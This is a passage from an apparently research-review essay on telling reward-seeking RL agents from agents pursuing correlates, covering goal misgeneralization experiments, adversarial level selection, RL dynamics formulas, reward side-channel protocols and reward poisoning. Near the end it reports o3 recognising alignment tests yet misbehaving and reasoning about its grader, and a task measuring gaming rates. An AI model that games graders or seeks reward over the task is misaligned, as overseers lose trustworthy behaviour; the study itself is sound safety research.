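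These tests show which of two things an agent prefers, but not by how much. Turner's team proposed measuring the strength of a preference by offering the agent several correlates at once and varying their distances, much as in Amin and Singh's example of squares x and y. If the agent switches from one correlate to another whenever the other is much closer, it must value both to some extent. If it never makes even a short detour for a correlate, it presumably does not value that correlate.

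Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came close to doing this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a study that Turner supervised. They examined one of the original maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. They collected 5,239 test mazes in which the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner, so the agent had to choose between them.

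The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it was far from ignoring the cheese. The result depends heavily on the details of training, since the two agents whose cheese had been confined to the corner square, or to a 2-by-2 block around it, did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 region.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the agent's choice from three distances. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was:

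- few steps from the point where the routes parted;
- close to that point in a straight line, ignoring walls;
- close to the top-right corner.

Predictions based on these three distances were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent therefore seems to have had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

The straight-line distance helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers had accounted for the number of steps. This is surprising because the mouse can't walk through walls, so if it plans ahead, it should care only about the steps. The researchers therefore suggested that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the pursuit. The effect was weaker or absent in several of the agents trained with other cheese regions, and in one it had the opposite sign, so I would not rely on it much.

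 The number of steps is the more reliable influence.

The agent also clearly detected the cheese's location. At one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activity laid over the maze) tracked the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So when this agent passes up the cheese, the reason is probably not a failure to detect it.

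Distances can show how strongly each item attracts the agent, but not why. Suppose the cheese is *a* steps away, the corner is *b* steps away, and the agent discounts the future by γ per step. If it wants the two things for their own sake, with values v, it goes for the cheese when

γᵃ · v(cheese) > γᵇ · v(corner).

If it wants reward and is unsure where to find it, it goes for the cheese when

γᵃ · p(cheese) > γᵇ · p(corner),

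where p is the probability it gives to being paid there. Varying *a* and *b* reveals a ratio, and nothing in the agent's choices shows whether it is a ratio of values or of probabilities. The best single predictor in the maze study, the distance between the cheese and the top-right region, makes sense either way. Cheese far from the corner looks less like the cheese the agent learned to pursue, and also less like the cheese that paid.

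### Colour against shape

In another version of the maze, the rewarded object was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position did not correlate with reward. Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Similarly, in an earlier version, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

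Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether these agents prefer colour to shape, and found a more complicated explanation. They first noticed that the original maze game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from the agent not seeing the line.

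They built a simpler maze in which both objects were visible and the agent could always reach either without crossing the other. They then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

The apparent preference for colour over shape depended partly on which colour channel each agent happened to use. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red values or only the green ones, and training does not favour either. To an agent that relies on green values, a green line looks much like the old yellow target, but a red line is hard to see. On a black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green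 line, and this choice explained a little over half of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56).

In this study's invisible-object control, agents on their way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it. By that standard, small departures from 100% in such tests are little evidence against a full preference.

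More recent work finds that shape can matter more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, then gave each agent all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They gave every object a score s for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

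P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two objects during training. Shape tended to influence their choices more than colour did. Each agent had only one random seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, though the large number of agents partly makes up for this.

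Most of these agents had trained on two objects in succession, and they still valued features of the first object after training on the second. This could reflect a lasting preference for the old goal, but an agent that wanted reward and remembered that crosses used to bring it would also keep choosing crosses. The first object did not appear in the second stage, so the agents never had a chance to learn that it no longer brought reward.

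### Keys and chests

The last of the 2022 games tests an instrumental item. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and gives a reward, while collecting a key gives none. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. The game displays the agent's inventory in the top-right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys shown there while chests remained unopened.

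The keys-and-chests result is somewhat better evidence against reward-seeking than CoinRun. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level always came together, so the agent could not tell from experience which one produced the reward. With keys and chests, the agent was always rewarded when a chest opened and never when it picked up a key. An agent that had kept track of this, and could see how few chests there were, would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough.

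Collecting too many keys in the test could still be reward-seeking. In training, every extra key let the agent open another chest, so an agent that had learned only "more keys, more reward" would over-collect whether it wanted keys or reward. The agent's approach to the inventory display is harder to explain this way, because it already owned the keys shown there. That behavior looks more like a habit of approaching anything that resembles a key, although an agent that mistook the display for part of the maze might also approach it to get reward.

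### Could these agents still be seeking reward?

Moving the correlate works well for telling one correlate from another, such as a place from an object, a direction from a wall or, with enough care over what the agent sees, a colour from a shape. It is much worse at detecting reward-seeking, because the agent's behaviour is equally likely whether it likes the old place or still expects reward there.

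One might object that a sensible reward-seeker would at least have picked up the coin. In CoinRun the coin often lies between the agent and the end of the level. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that the coin is what pays, and 1 − p that it is the end of the level. Fetching the coin on the way takes d extra steps. If the detour is safe, and the agent does not expect the coin to end the episode without paying, fetching it is worthwhile whenever

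p / (1 − p) > 1 − γᵈ.

Langosco and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999. At that discount, an agent should make a 10-step detour to fetch the coin if it thinks there is even about a 1% chance that the coin gives reward. If the detour carries a 5% risk of death, the threshold rises to roughly 5%. In training, the agent had received reward on touching the coin in level after level, so an agent that was reasoning about the source of reward would be unlikely to be 99% sure that the coin was irrelevant.

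This is a good argument against an agent that weighs possible sources of reward. It has less force against a cruder reward-seeker that ties its expectation of reward to the end of the level and has never taken the coin into account. Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that such an agent may not even recognise a coin in an unusual place. When jbkjr and Langosco looked inside the other team's CoinRun agent, they found one feature that responded to coins in ordinary levels, but none that detected coins reliably once the coins had moved. Jacob Hilton commented on their report that the test levels also used a slightly different version of the game than the agent had trained on, so they were unfamiliar in other ways besides the moved coin.

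The simpler description, "it runs right", is probably correct for small networks with no reward input and no memory. But the reason to prefer it comes from what we know about the networks and doesn't depend on the experiment that moved the coin.

These experiments also do not offer the clean choice between reward and task that Turner's definition requires. In CoinRun, touching the coin is both the task and the only source of reward, so an agent that misses the coin fails the task and gets no reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralization, but it also classifies reward tampering as a form of it. The term, as used there, therefore does not imply that an agent is uninterested in reward.

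Højmark and colleagues note that further training usually reduces mistakes about what is rewarded, but here the weights are fixed, so the agent could learn of its mistake only from what it observes during the test. The one faint clue is that in training the episode ended as soon as the agent reached the coin, whereas in the test the game continues after it reaches the end of the level. The agents without memory could not have noticed this difference in timing. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained had a memory and might have noticed it, but it had never needed to turn back and search for a coin, so it had no reason to learn what such a delay meant.

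## Varying the correlate during training

The CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin had trained only in levels where going right led to the coin. Experimenters can change this by separating the coin from the end of the level in some of the training levels. If they train a series of agents with different amounts of separation and give them all the same test, they get a dose-response curve. The dose is how often, or how far, the correlate is separated from the intended goal in training, and the response is what the agent does when the two are separated in the test.

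A sweep of this kind shows how much contrary evidence an agent needs before it drops a correlate. The agent may then switch to a better correlate, such as the coin, though its new goal is harder to establish. But some researchers expect that sufficiently varied training will favour seeking reward, because no other strategy will work everywhere.

### How often and how far

Langosco and colleagues ran the first sweeps in 2022, varying how often the coin in CoinRun was in a random place during training. When only 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) had random coins, agents in the test were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and more randomization helped further. The team also recorded how often each agent died or got stuck, to avoid mistaking a loss of skill for a change of goal.

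In the maze, they varied how far the cheese could be from the top-right corner by placing it at random within a region whose size ranged from 1 to 16. They then tested the agents in mazes with cheese anywhere. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues later examined an agent trained with a 5-by-5 region, an intermediate amount of variation, and it had some interest in both the cheese and the corner.

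The maze agents appear to have needed far more contrary evidence than the CoinRun agents because their training mazes never contradicted a looser rule about position. In a 5-by-5 region, the cheese is off the corner square in 24 of 25 positions, so most training mazes contradicted the rule "go to the corner square", but none contradicted "go to the top-right part of the maze, then look for the cheese". A random coin in CoinRun could be anywhere the agent could reach, so even a few such levels counted against every rule based on position.

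The cost of each separation matters too. If a share α of the training levels separates the correlate from the goal, and following the correlate loses an average return of L in those levels, the agent gives up

α · L

per level on average. An agent that loses 0.02 in 96% of levels gives up about as much as one that loses 1 in 2% of them. A sweep that reports only how often the correlate failed therefore leaves out half of the dose.

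Shah and colleagues varied the length of training episodes in a game called Monster Gridworld. Apples gave reward and monster attacks took it away. Shields gave no reward but protected the agent, and each blocked attack destroyed both the monster and the shield. Shields were useful only while monsters remained. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer test episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the later, monster-free part of the game, and they switched to apples at that point.

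Changing episode length is a less direct way to vary how closely the correlate tracks reward than changing coin position, because a longer episode also changes how far in the future an action can earn reward. The result is still consistent with the others, since the short-episode agents had rarely been in a situation where collecting another shield was a waste of time.

### Why ordinary training can tolerate a correlate

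Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how rare the contrary levels can be before training may fail to correct the agent. In their model, a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, meaning that pursuing the proxy there can reduce the return by more than C, and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, a larger share, β, of the levels the agent encounters is C-distinguishing.

Ordinary training aims to maximize the average return over a fixed mix of levels, but with limited time and computing power it may produce a policy whose return is only within a small margin ε of the best. The first theorem applies to returns scaled between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best return after training.

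The proof constructs such a policy. In the non-distinguishing levels it does as well as any policy could. In the others it might get nothing at all, but these make up only a share α of training, so

V(proxy policy) ≥ V(best policy) − α ≥ V(best policy) − ε.

Suppose α and ε are both 0.01, C is 0.9, and every level after training is distinguishing. The proxy policy then loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.9 afterwards.

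The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. A policy that fetches the cheese also lies within the margin, and only experiments can show which one training produces.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent where it falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. They call this shortfall *regret*, and it is the same max V(π′) − V(π) used to define a distinguishing level. An adversary, another part of the training program, searches for mixes of levels that give the current agent high regret, and the agent trains on them. The *minimax expected regret* objective is to minimize the agent's regret on the worst possible mix.

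The second theorem shows that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible return on every mix of levels drawn from the same space. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on the worst mix, and therefore on every mix. The bound does not depend on α, because the adversary can concentrate on the distinguishing levels however rare they were initially.

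The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary is from optimal. If the agent sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound has to allow for it.

Using regret instead of low return matters because some levels are hard or impossible for any agent. An adversary that chose levels only for their low return could fill training with unsolvable mazes, from which the mouse would learn nothing about cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that choosing levels this way can leave an agent pursuing the proxy.

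They tested two practical adversaries. *Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret. At each step, it either draws new levels from the original mix and estimates the agent's regret on them, or trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. ACCEL, the more flexible method, also makes small random edits to levels it has just used, to look for similar ones with high regret.

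Both need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The realistic estimator uses the highest return the agent has ever obtained there. The other, called an oracle, calculates the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is possible in small mazes but rarely elsewhere.

### Results in three mazes

The team varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They tested each agent on 256 generated levels designed to separate the proxy from the goal. In Keys and Chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

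| Environment | Proxy | Share α at which ordinary training led to the true goal | Training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Top-left corner | About 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting keys | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every positive share with the oracle, but did worse than ordinary training with the realistic estimator |

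In Cheese in the Corner at α = 1%, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the highest possible return. Every adversary corrected this behavior, but ordinary training did not. The adversary usually chose distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix, as the theory predicts. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

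The 2% that was enough in CoinRun does not conflict with the 10% needed in two of the mazes. Langosco and colleagues tested no share between 0 and 2%, so the CoinRun threshold might be even lower. A CoinRun agent going right will hit some randomly placed coins by accident, while a mouse in the corner of a large maze may be far from the cheese. The environments differ in how much reward an agent loses by following the correlate, what input the network receives, and how easy the alternative is to learn, so there is no reason to expect a universal threshold.

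At intermediate values of α, an average score can also hide differences between cheese positions. In one maze layout, the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions and recorded each agent's return at each one. Agents trained with a higher α or a better method succeeded at more of the positions. An agent that reaches the cheese half the time may therefore fetch it reliably from some positions and ignore it at others, rather than have a weak interest in it everywhere. These results come from one trained agent per setting, so their details may not be typical.

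The adversaries often failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. Level replay can only repeat levels it has already drawn, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could separate the cheese from the corner, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0. The original mix therefore doesn't have to contain distinguishing levels if the designer gives the adversary edits that can create them.

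In Keys and Chests, the realistic estimator caused the problem. A distinguishing level had only three chests, so the agent was unlikely to achieve a high return there by luck. The highest return so far was then well below what was possible, so the estimator underestimated the regret. As a result, the adversary neglected the levels that would have corrected the agent, and ACCEL's extra flexibility seems to have made this worse.

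### A better correlate is still not reward

A mouse that learns to fetch the cheese wherever it lies may want the cheese itself, or it may want reward and expect to get it by reaching the cheese. Reaching the cheese gave reward in every level, so both explanations predict the mouse's behavior equally well, however much the cheese's position varied during training.

A network could also follow subtler correlates than cheese. In the mazes, it could learn to go wherever a certain pattern of input values occurs. In CoinRun, it might pursue a yellow patch of a certain size. Either behavior would look like pursuing the intended goal until a level separated the correlate from the goal, just as pursuing the end of the level did.

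The minimax theorem does not help to separate these explanations, since it guarantees that the agent gets nearly as much reward as possible, and a reward-seeker that knows cheese is rewarded can do this just as well as an agent that likes cheese. The guarantee also covers only levels in the original space, where reaching the cheese always earns reward.

The theorem also assumes that the reward remains correct in rare levels. Suppose a bug gave the mouse more reward for touching a certain wall than for reaching the cheese. A mouse that went for the cheese would have high regret in levels with that wall, so a good adversary would select those levels and the mouse would learn to touch the wall. This would separate cheese from reward, but the mouse's behavior still wouldn't show whether it was seeking reward or had learned a new habit of touching walls.

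*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* provides a way to see which traits a sweep can affect. It adapts the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its association with reproductive success. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor w(y), with an average of 1 under the old policy. For a trait z that each response has to some degree, the average then changes by

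Δ E[z] = E[w · z] − E[z] = Cov(w, z).

A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it gain probability overall. In tests on language models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, estimates based on the Price equation closely tracked the measured changes in traits.

Moving the coin in some levels reduces the covariance between "goes to the end" and reward. It does not separate "fetches the coin" from "fetches whatever is rewarded", because the two lead to the same actions and so have the same w. If a language model writes out its reasoning, though, "mentions the grader" is a trait of the response, and training can make it more or less common even when the final answers are identical. As the opening section explained, mentioning reward does not prove that the model is acting to get it.

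### Why more variety might favour reward-seeking

The opening section described the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training can favour reward-seeking, provided that reasoning about reward transfers well between environments. Testing this requires a way to measure what makes a trait spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that change how common a trait is, so researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

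Simple arithmetic shows how variety could favour a strategy that transfers well. Suppose training divides a fixed number of updates equally among N environments. A rule has an advantage g over its alternatives in each environment where training can reinforce it, and a fraction τ of each update carries over to every other environment. The average push towards using the rule in a given environment is then

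g · [1 + (N − 1)τ] / N.

With one environment, this is g for any rule. With 100, it is still about 0.5g for a rule with τ = 0.5, but only about 0.02g for one with τ = 0.01. A trick that works in a single coding exercise probably has a low τ. The rule "work out what the grader wants and do that" could have a high τ, if learning to do this in one task also makes a model more inclined to do it in others.

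How common the strategy was at the start also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which tries to predict how reinforcement learning will change a language model's behaviours, gives a rule for this. A behaviour found in a fraction π of responses, with an average normalized advantage Ā, gains log-weight κη · π · Ā in each batch, where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose there is one alternative, and the behaviour's reward is g standard deviations higher. The advantages have to average to zero, so they are (1 − π)g for the behaviour and −πg for the alternative. Subtracting the two changes in log-weight gives the change in the behaviour's log-odds, L = ln[π / (1 − π)]:

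ΔL = 2κη · g · π(1 − π).

A rare behaviour therefore grows very slowly at first, however useful it is. By this formula, a behaviour that starts in 1 of every 1,000 responses takes more than nine times as long to reach half of all responses as one that starts in 1 of every 100. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that starting prevalence and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than prevalence alone.

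Combining the two formulas gives a rough estimate of the effect of variety. Suppose a local trick begins in 10% of responses and reward-seeking in 1%, with the same g and the transfer rates above. In a single environment, the trick's log-odds grow about 9 times faster because it starts out more common. With 100 environments, better transfer gives reward-seeking a 25-fold advantage, so its log-odds grow faster than the trick's. If reward-seeking begins in only 0.1% of responses, the trick's log-odds grow about 90 times faster in a single environment, and they still grow faster with 100 environments.

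In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the number of environments required grows approximately as a power of how rare reward-seeking was at the start. The toy model distinguishes two advantages reward-seeking might have within an environment. It might earn more reward from the start, or begin no better but improve faster, for instance because thinking about the grader leads the agent to try more promising strategies.

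One commenter on the post thought the opposite quite plausible, because a motive specific to the task might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. Another pointed out that reward-seeking may depend on skill at the particular task anyway. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward still has to write the program, and if the guess doesn't improve the result, nothing in training favors the extra reasoning.

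Reward-seeking is also not the only trait that can generalise. As another comment notes, arithmetic probably transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Redwood Research considers a wider family of "fitness-seeking" motives, which all aim in some way at doing well under training's selection, and argues that reward-seeking is not especially privileged among them. Varied training might therefore favour general skills or another fitness-seeking motive, even if the mathematics of transfer is right.

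The coin sweeps provide little support for this prediction and no evidence against it. The coin gave reward in every level, so "get the coin" was as general a goal as "get reward". The networks also received neither reward as an input nor text about graders, so they probably began training with little or no reward-seeking. Variety can favour reward-seeking over pursuing any particular object only if different objects give reward in different environments. The lever-pulling network with memory from the opening section is closer to this situation, because the lever that gave reward kept changing.

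Language models train on many tasks with different scoring rules, so the prediction applies more directly to them. Højmark and colleagues found that one model sided more with its grader at later stages of a training run. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not replicate the effect. Neither result tests the prediction directly, because comparing stages of one run changes the amount of training, not its variety.

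### What a sweep would have to measure

To tell whether an agent has learned to pursue reward or just a better correlate of it, an experimenter would have to vary which object gives the reward as well as where that object is. Let δ be the share of training levels in which an object other than the coin gives the reward. The existing coin sweeps vary α but hold δ at zero. If δ is positive and the agent can tell which object gives the reward, always fetching the coin loses reward in training, while tracking reward does not.

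The agent could still learn to follow a correlate of reward, such as a light that marks the rewarded object in every level. Varying the signal as well would stop the agent from relying on the light alone, but it might learn a longer rule, such as "go to the light or follow the arrow". The final test should therefore identify the rewarded object in a way that the agent can understand but did not encounter in training. A reward-seeker would then change its target, while an agent that follows lights and arrows would have no reason to.

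Even the old sweep over α would be more informative with an added test in which the coin gives no reward and the agent has had a chance to learn this. If more random coins in training had only strengthened the agents' tendency to pursue coins, agents trained with higher α should pursue the worthless coin more often, whereas agents that had learned to seek reward should ignore it. The researchers would need to confirm separately that the agents knew the coin was worthless.

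*Physics of RL* proposes using language models to test the prediction about variety. Researchers would choose tasks in which reasoning about reward gives a measurable advantage, and fine-tune the model to reason this way often enough for a small experiment to detect changes. They would first train on each task alone to check whether a larger advantage makes reward-seeking spread faster, and how far both the reasoning and the task skills carry over to other tasks. They would then train on groups of tasks. If the prediction is right, larger groups should need less initial fine-tuning before reward-seeking takes over.

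Every group should receive the same total amount of training, so that the effect of variety can be separated from the effect of more training. Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds. A general skill such as arithmetic would make a useful comparison. If varied training improves arithmetic on new tasks but does not make the model respond more to changes in what its grader rewards, it has helped the model generalize without making it a reward-seeker.

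## Showing the agent a reward indicator that conflicts with the correlate

The mouse and the CoinRun agents never saw their reward, so even a reward-seeking agent would have had to guess where it was. An experimenter can remove the guesswork by displaying the reward on the screen, and can then make this indicator conflict with the correlate. In the corridor, for example, the coin could stay at the right-hand end while the number on the screen went up only when the agent walked left.

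### The indicator light and the side-channel

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wondered what would happen if an agent could observe its reward during training. Ngo compared this to people having a small light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they did something to increase the number or fitness of their descendants. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not easily make them care about it. With the light, they might have developed motives aimed at it, and discovered only later that a physical calculation switched it on.

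Ngo thought that showing an agent its reward would probably improve its judgement about what was worth pursuing. It would also make the agent more likely to develop goals aimed at reward itself, and so to tamper with whatever produces the reward. Designers would eventually have to remove the indicator if they wanted the agent to work unsupervised.

Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) turned the question into an experiment called "reward side-channels". The side-channel is an extra route by which reward reaches the agent as well as the training algorithm. The protocol runs as follows:

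1. Train an agent by reinforcement learning, and include the reward from its previous step in what it observes. Its network should have a memory, so that it can keep track of reward over many steps.
2. After training, change the reward that the agent observes.
3. Measure how far the agent goes on pursuing the original reward and how far it switches to the displayed one.
4. Repeat this with an agent that never sees its reward, and with an agent that sees, before each move, the reward that every available action would bring.

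The agent without an indicator shows how well an agent can do the task using only the rest of the picture. Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the displayed reward, or first passing it through a function such as a neural network with random weights. Another idea was to make the agent work to get the leaked information.

### Stored goals and goals that refer to a signal

Hubinger wanted to know whether training writes a goal into an agent's weights, which Hubinger called *internalization*, or whether the agent's goal refers to something that it finds in its environment, which Hubinger called *modelling*. The altered display should separate the two:

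| What the agent has learned | Original reward in the test | Displayed reward in the test |
|---|---|---|
| An internalized goal | Still earns it, or fails | Fails to earn it |
| A goal that refers to the signal | Fails to earn it | Earns it |

An agent that wants coins and an agent that always runs right both have internalized goals in this sense. If the coin stays at the right-hand end, altering the display does not distinguish them. The experimenter could separate the two by also moving the coin, so that the coin, the end of the level and the place where the number rises are all in different directions.

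An agent that fails to earn either reward is hard to interpret. Hubinger lists this outcome under internalization, presumably because an agent with a stored goal might perform badly when the numbers no longer match what it sees. But an agent trying to raise the number could also earn neither reward, if it abandoned the coin and then failed to work out how to raise the number. The experimenter would need to check that the agent was able to earn the displayed reward.

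The result could also be mixed, with the agent collecting some coins and sometimes going where the number rises. Hubinger's protocol can detect this because it measures how much the agent switches, but it does not distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking.

### Before the choice or after it

Suppose the agent reaches a fork and sees "left: 1, right: 0" before it moves. It can choose the direction with the higher number without any memory. This is harder for an agent that sees only the reward from its previous step, because it has to go left for some reason, see the number rise, remember this, and go left again.

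If the second agent always goes right, it will learn that the right-hand end now shows 0, but not that the left-hand end shows 1. To learn that, it has to search. If the number rises at only one of k possible places, an agent that tries them in random order without repeats needs (k + 1)/2 visits on average to find that place, or 5.5 visits for ten places. If the episode ends after the first visit, the agent cannot switch, even if it seeks reward.

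Showing the reward in advance does not always help, because the display covers only the next action. In CoinRun, every available action has a reward of 0 until the agent is about to touch the coin, so the display would be blank for most of the level. In Go, there is no reward until the last move. Someone replying to Ngo suggested handling rewards that arrive only at the end by joining several episodes into one, so that the agent can see the results of earlier games while it plays later ones.

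An agent that follows a display it sees before acting may not be seeking reward, since it may have learned only to press the button with the biggest number. If the display appears afterwards, an agent may ignore it even though it wants reward, because it is bad at searching for it.

### Giving the agent a reason to trust the indicator

If going to the coin is always rewarded in training, the agent never has to learn to read the reward indicator. The same is true if the indicator is a light that always shines on the same corner of a gridworld. In the test, an agent that hasn't learned to read the indicator would keep going to the coin and look as if it had internalized a goal.

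Adding noise makes the problem worse, because a sensible reward-seeker trusts the more reliable source. Suppose the coin marked the place that paid in a share c of the training levels, and the indicator marked it in a share l, with independent errors. When the two disagree in the test and one of them must be right, the odds that the coin is right are

c(1 − l) / [(1 − c)l].

If the coin was right 99% of the time and the indicator 90%, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of the coin when the two conflict. An agent that seeks only reward should then go to the coin, as would an agent that has internalized the coin as its goal. If the two figures are swapped, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of the indicator, and the two agents should behave differently. An experimenter who adds noise to the indicator should therefore separate the coin from reward more often than the indicator is wrong.

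In the simplest version of the experiment, the coin and the indicator both always predict reward correctly in training, so the formula gives 0/0. The agent's training therefore doesn't determine which one it should trust when they disagree.

The experimenter could also pass the reward through a random function before displaying it, so that a reward of 1 might appear on the screen as 0.3 and a reward of 0 as 0.8. A small network has no built-in bias toward large numbers, so it could learn to seek 0.3 just as well, as long as different rewards are displayed as different numbers. The experimenter could then check whether the agent is pursuing the sign that used to accompany reward or just maximizing the displayed number.

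### The nearest experiment on a gridworld agent

No published study appears to have run Hubinger's full protocol on a game or gridworld agent, though someone may have done it under another name, for example as a test that alters the score on a game's screen. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) came close in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, while studying how to protect agents from false reward information.

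Their agent was a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained to predict the best action from a record of earlier positions, actions and rewards. During the test its weights stayed fixed, and it started with an empty record that grew with every step. In one environment, a 5-by-5 grid, the agent saw only its own position. One hidden square gave a reward of 1 and another gave 2. In 40% of steps, an attacking program could raise or lower the agent's observed reward by 1.

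The agent relied on the rewards it saw. It collected a true reward of 306.8 per episode without interference, but random changes to the display reduced this to 266.2, and an attacker trained against this agent reduced it to 143.5.

This result does not show that the agent was a reward-seeker. The grid had no visible coin or other correlate for the display to conflict with, so the display was the only way to find the right square. Sasnauskas and colleagues also measured only the true reward, so the agent may have pursued the false rewards or may have got lost. And the agent had learned by copying correct actions, not by reinforcement learning.

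They then trained the agent further while attackers tampered with its display. The new version collected about 267 with or without the same attacker. It had learned to discount the display, so it did worse than the original agent when the display was accurate. An indicator's influence in a test therefore depends on how reliable it was in training, as the odds formula predicts for a reward-seeker.

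### A truthful indicator is one more correlate

If someone runs Hubinger's experiment and the agent abandons the coin to make the number on the screen rise, the agent may be following the display rather than seeking reward, much as other agents follow a wall or a yellow gem. During training, the coin, the displayed number, and the reward used to update the agent's weights always went together. The experiment separates the coin from the displayed number but leaves that number tied to the reward.

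Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make this point more generally about an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations. Such an agent can never distinguish a message from what the message is about. If its designers send a large reward to show that they are pleased with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and nothing it observes can prove this wrong.

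Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives an example in which designers want an apricot on a plate and arrange things so that putting one there is the only practical way for the agent to receive a certain input. A more capable agent might find other ways to produce the same input, and until then no one could see whether it was pursuing the apricot or the input. Arbital also outlines a toy problem with a simulated camera to study this, but describes it as untested.

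To distinguish an agent that pursues reward from one that pursues its indicator, an experimenter needs an indicator that is disconnected from real reward and an agent that can recognise the disconnection. In the gridworld, each light might have a visible cable. Over many training levels, the agent could learn that a light with a cut cable doesn't indicate where reward is. In the test, the coin lies on one tile, a light of a new colour with a cut cable shines on a second, and a connected light of another new colour shines on a third. An agent that pursues coins should go to the first tile, one that pursues lights may go to the second or third, and one that pursues reward should go to the third.

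Someone could still object that the agent has learned to like lights with cables. Cohen and colleagues' argument suggests that no single test will end such objections. But each new test can rule out a simpler correlate, and the remaining rules that the agent could be following get longer and come closer to describing where reward comes from.

The agent's weights are fixed during the test, so no training algorithm is using any reward. "Real reward" can therefore only mean what the agent has reason to expect, given how its training worked. The experimenter has to build up that expectation level by level for a small network, but a description in the prompt may be enough for a language model.

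### An odd number or an even one

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a simple experiment of this kind on language models. The user asks for an even number, but a metadata field elsewhere in the prompt indicates that an odd number will be rewarded. The researchers called the share of odd answers the *gaming rate*.

The researchers built this task after noticing that, during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 increasingly wrote that it might be in an alignment test. They first thought the model was trying to work out whether a situation was real, but it would often identify a test correctly, keep reasoning at length, and then misbehave anyway. In almost every environment, it seemed to be thinking about the grader or the reward. The researchers wanted a task so bare that the question of whether it was real could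 not arise.

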